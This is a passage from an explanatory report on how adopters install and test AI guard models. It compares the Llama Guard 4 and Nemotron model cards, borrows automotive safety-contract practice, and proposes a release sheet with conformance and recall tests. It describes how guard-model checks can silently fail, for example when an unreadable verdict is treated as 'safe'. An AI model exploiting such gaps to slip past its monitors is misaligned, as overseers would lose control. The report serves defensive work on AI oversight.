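Scores from different organisations also differed by more than the tool's 5 percent threshold in 94 of 181 groups of comparable scores. For example, Hugging Face reported 20.9 percent for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8 percent. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models under the same name.

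### What two guard-model cards contain

A developer usually documents a released model in a model card, a page that describes its purpose, training and test results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found a card for 99.6 percent of them and safety-specific fields for 75.2 percent. But a card can include a long discussion of safety and still have no instructions for connecting the model to an adopter's system.

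Adopters may also struggle to find the information a card does contain. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found usage information under 97 different section names. The original 2019 model-card format has a place for decision thresholds, according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025). But *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found only one guideline for stating how long developers will keep a model's safety and security up to date.

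The table compares two guard models' cards with the six interface assumptions, and adds two items that an adopter needs when installing a model. The cards are the one for Llama Guard 4 in NVIDIA's model catalogue and *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview*, which NVIDIA wrote for its own guard model.

| What an adopter needs | Llama Guard 4 | Nemotron Safety Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Input form | Prompts and replies, as text or images; code that applies the template; no maximum length | Full template for prompts and replies; nine languages; up to about 8,000 tokens |
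| Policy and taxonomy | 14 categories with definitions | 23 category names without definitions; adopters may add others |
| Output form | "safe", or "unsafe" with category codes | JSON with separate verdicts on the user and the reply, and one list of category names |
| Meaning of the score | No score or threshold | No score or threshold |
| Runtime | Exact library release, 16-bit precision, no random sampling | Hardware and serving software, but no sampling settings |
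| Version | "v1.0"; no policy on changes | "v1.0", although the name ends in "v3"; no policy on changes |
| Unreadable output | No instructions | No instructions |
| Worked examples | One unsafe request | One unsafe request, with and without a safe reply |

Llama Guard 4's card reports that, in Meta's own test, the model caught 69 percent of unsafe English replies and wrongly flagged 11 percent of safe ones. In seven other languages, it caught 43 percent of unsafe replies. The card also says that judging defamation, intellectual property and election claims may require current facts. An adopter can therefore learn from the card that even a perfect installation would miss many harmful replies.

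Neither card would help that adopter set a threshold. The example code for Llama Guard 4 also limits the verdict to 10 tokens, which could cut off a longer list of categories. fips-agents' guide to the same model allows for about 20.

The Nemotron card gives the full template, but some of its details could trip up adopters. It lists MP4 video as an input format for a model that takes only text, and it gives five test results without naming the measure. The prompt lists "Guns and Illegal Weapons" as S4, but the model's answer in the example is "guns and illegal weapons", so code that looks for "S4" or the capitalized name would find nothing. If the model flags both the request and the reply, the single list of categories doesn't show which message violated which category.

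### The safety element out of context

Carmakers face a similar problem when they buy a part from a supplier who doesn't know what car it will go into. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics malfunction. Its guideline, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012), has a chapter on such parts, which it calls "safety elements out of context". Microcontrollers and general-purpose software are typical examples.

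The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains how this works for software. The supplier assumes what safety requirements the part will have to meet, then develops and tests it against them. The supplier also writes down the "assumptions of use", the conditions that the surrounding system must satisfy. Both lists go into a safety manual, along with integration instructions.

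The company that builds the part into a vehicle, called the integrator, then has to do several things:

- Check that the supplier's assumed requirements match the vehicle's real ones.
- Make sure that the vehicle meets every assumption of use.
- Add other safety measures, or reject the part, if either check fails.
- Justify any departure from the safety manual.

This is an assume-guarantee contract with a named person responsible for each side. Suppliers use the idea in practice. In *Abbreviations and Definitions*, the chipmaker Microchip requires the integrator to verify and fulfil all the assumptions of use.

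Another example from ZVEI concerns software for a steering-column lock, which needs to know the car's speed. A safety analysis led to an extra rule that the software may set the speed to zero only when it has received a valid value. Without that rule, the software could treat the car as parked when the signal is lost, much as host code can treat a missing guardrail verdict as "safe".

Writing the assumptions down doesn't ensure that anyone checks them. ZVEI warns that integrators can easily overlook the work involved. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* adds that the standard specifies what information integrators need but gives no guidance on capturing and validating the assumptions systematically. The paper proposes separating conditions that must hold in every system from those that matter only in some configurations. For a guard model, the correct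 template would be required in every system, while a recall figure for German replies would matter only in some.

### Where the analogy fails

The method suits the template, output format and software versions, because an adopter can check each with a yes or no. It works less well for a guard model's accuracy, because ISO excludes nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. A guard model may miss an unusually worded threat even though every part works as its developer built it.

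A later document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with this gap. It separates malfunctions from "functional insufficiencies", where an AI system isn't good enough for its task. It concludes that AI uses vary too much for detailed general requirements, and calls for each project to make its own argument that its system is safe. ISO has already marked the document for revision, according to its catalogue entry (2024).

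*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a camera system that recognises stop signs. One requirement is that the system detect a sign within 80 metres in 95 percent of video frames. The developer defines the expected inputs by driving conditions and image format. If the system meets a requirement for only some of those inputs, the developer must report this to the team that builds the rest of the vehicle.

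A guard model's developer could report limits in the same way, for example that recall falls on texts longer than 1,000 words. But a car can combine results from many frames of the same sign, while a guard model often classifies a message only once. Engineers can also estimate how many stop signs a car will pass in 1,000 miles. It is much harder to describe what users might type, and what counts as harmful depends on the adopter's policy.

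The two industries also differ in who is responsible. A carmaker can write a supplier's duties into a purchase contract, but many guard-model developers never learn who downloaded their model. ZVEI gives no figures on how many integration faults its method prevents, so the case for borrowing it depends on the two industries having similar problems.

### What official guidance asks for

The US standards agency NIST has come closest to covering this subject with *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft standard for documenting datasets and models. The draft defines a model as its architecture and parameters only. That definition includes a guard model released by itself but excludes the code that parses and acts on the model's verdict.

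The draft specifically excludes guardrail classifiers that a developer ships with another model. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that including them would raise the question of how to document whole AI systems, and that there is too little literature on this to build a standard. They also found no principled way to include some parts of the surrounding system and leave out others, and they invited suggestions.

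The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had already urged NIST to give clearer guidance on whole systems in its response to an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

NIST took comments on the draft until September 16, 2026. It plans to submit the final version to a standards organisation, where it may change, and any resulting standard would be voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a separate draft, which covers how to run and report automated tests of language models, so that draft is more relevant to harnesses than to guard models.

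The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give downstream companies some integration details, including input and output formats and relevant software versions. The European Commission's 2025 code of practice helps those developers comply. A narrow classifier such as a guard model probably falls outside these rules. An ISO document calls for the most similar disclosure, a report of known insufficiencies, but only for AI in road vehicles.

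### A release sheet for a guard model

A guard model's developer could borrow the idea of the safety manual without waiting for a standard. The table shows a possible short release sheet for an imaginary model.

| Item | Example entry | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Template | One file, identified by its digest; the last message is the one to judge; speaker labels are "User" and "Agent" | Using a hand-typed or outdated template |
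| Taxonomy and version | List 3.0, with 14 definitions and permanent names such as "self_harm"; new categories untested | Applying an old rule to a renumbered category |
| Meaning of the score | Probability of the token "unsafe" after the opening blank line; calibrated on a test set that was half unsafe | Reading the probability of "safe", or copying a threshold |
| Tested input forms | English prompts and replies of up to 1,000 words, with recall for each; agent logs and unfinished replies untested | Using the model on inputs it can't judge |
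| Behaviour on failure | Treat any unreadable verdict as an error, never as "safe"; reject text over the limit instead of cutting it | Letting unchecked messages through |
| Runtime | Named software versions, 16-bit precision, no random sampling, room for 60 output tokens | Getting different verdicts from the same model |
| Change policy | A new version number for any change to weights, template or categories; old versions available for 12 months | Missing an update that changes verdicts |
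| Reference inputs | 200 messages with expected verdicts, categories and scores; scores may differ by 0.01 | Running a faulty installation without noticing |

The developer could fill in most of these entries quickly, because the information is already in its test code. Measuring recall for each input form would take more work. A developer that hasn't measured it can write "untested", so that an adopter with agent logs at least knows to run a test first.

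Adopters may not read documentation. jamie-de applied the template incorrectly even though Meta had published it. The developer should therefore also release the sheet as a file that software can read, so that an installation script could check the template's digest against the one in the file and stop if they don't match.

The program that Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote to check their records catches missing fields and wrong data types, but it would accept a temperature of 999. A complete sheet can still describe a poor guard model. Nobody has tested whether a sheet like this would reduce integration faults.

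### Checking the installation

The adopter can run a conformance test by passing the reference inputs through the finished host system and comparing the results with the developer's. This requires no labelling, and a script can do it in minutes.

Two messages are too few. If a fault changes a share s of verdicts, and affects the reference messages as often as any others, the chance that n of them reveal it is

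1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If a fault changes 5 percent of verdicts, two test messages have about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and 60 have about a 95 percent chance. The set should include borderline messages, because a small change in the input is most likely to flip their verdicts. Comparing scores as well as verdicts can reveal a fault before any verdict changes.

The set also needs safe messages. Llama Guard 4's card has only one example, a request for help making a bomb, and an installation that flagged everything would pass it. Some reference messages should also test the surrounding code. For example, one could be too long, and for another the test could deliberately return a garbled verdict.

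Passing a conformance test shows that an installation behaves like the developer's copy. If the developer's copy wrongly returns "safe" for a reference message, a correct installation must return "safe" too. A guard model that catches only 69 percent of unsafe replies can therefore pass the test perfectly.

### Checking whether the component is good enough

A test of fitness measures whether the guard model catches enough of the adopter's own unsafe messages, under the adopter's own policy. NVIDIA recommends testing with data from the intended use, but its card doesn't give a sample size. To estimate a recall of about p to within a margin d at 95 percent confidence, the usual approximation is

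n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For a recall near 90 percent and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives

n = 3.8416 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384.2,

so the adopter needs 385 unsafe messages. If the guard model catches 347 of them, its estimated recall is 90.1 percent, with a range of about 87 to 93 percent.

The number of messages needed depends on the recall. If the guard model turns out to catch only 69 percent, the margin of error with 385 messages widens to 4.6 points, and getting it back to 3 would take just over 900 messages. At 90 percent recall, an adopter who wants a separate estimate for each of 14 categories needs 385 messages per category, or 5,390 in total.

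All 385 messages must be unsafe. If 7.18 percent of traffic is unsafe, as in Chu and colleagues' dataset, the adopter would have to label about 5,400 randomly chosen messages to find that many. At 0.5 percent, the adopter would have to label 77,000, which would take nearly 1,300 hours at one minute each. A small team could accept a margin of error of 5 points, which requires 139 unsafe messages, or 10 points, which requires 35. Even 35 would be enough to distinguish a recall of 90 percent from a recall of 55 percent.

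The formula assumes a random sample of the adopter's unsafe messages, so an adopter who labels extra high-scoring messages to save time needs a different formula for the margin. Hundreds of messages from a few users also provide less information than the same number from different users. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common analyses of benchmark results can rely on unstated assumptions and misjudge uncertainty.

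Measuring the false-positive rate requires a separate sample of safe messages, but these are easy to find. If the rate is near 2 percent, about 750 messages give a margin of error of 1 percentage point.

The adopter should run the conformance test first, because a poor fitness test result is hard to interpret if the template might be wrong. If the installation passes but recall is too low, the adopter needs a different threshold, a better-matched policy or another model. The adopter should repeat the conformance test after every software update, and the fitness test whenever the model, policy or kind of traffic changes.
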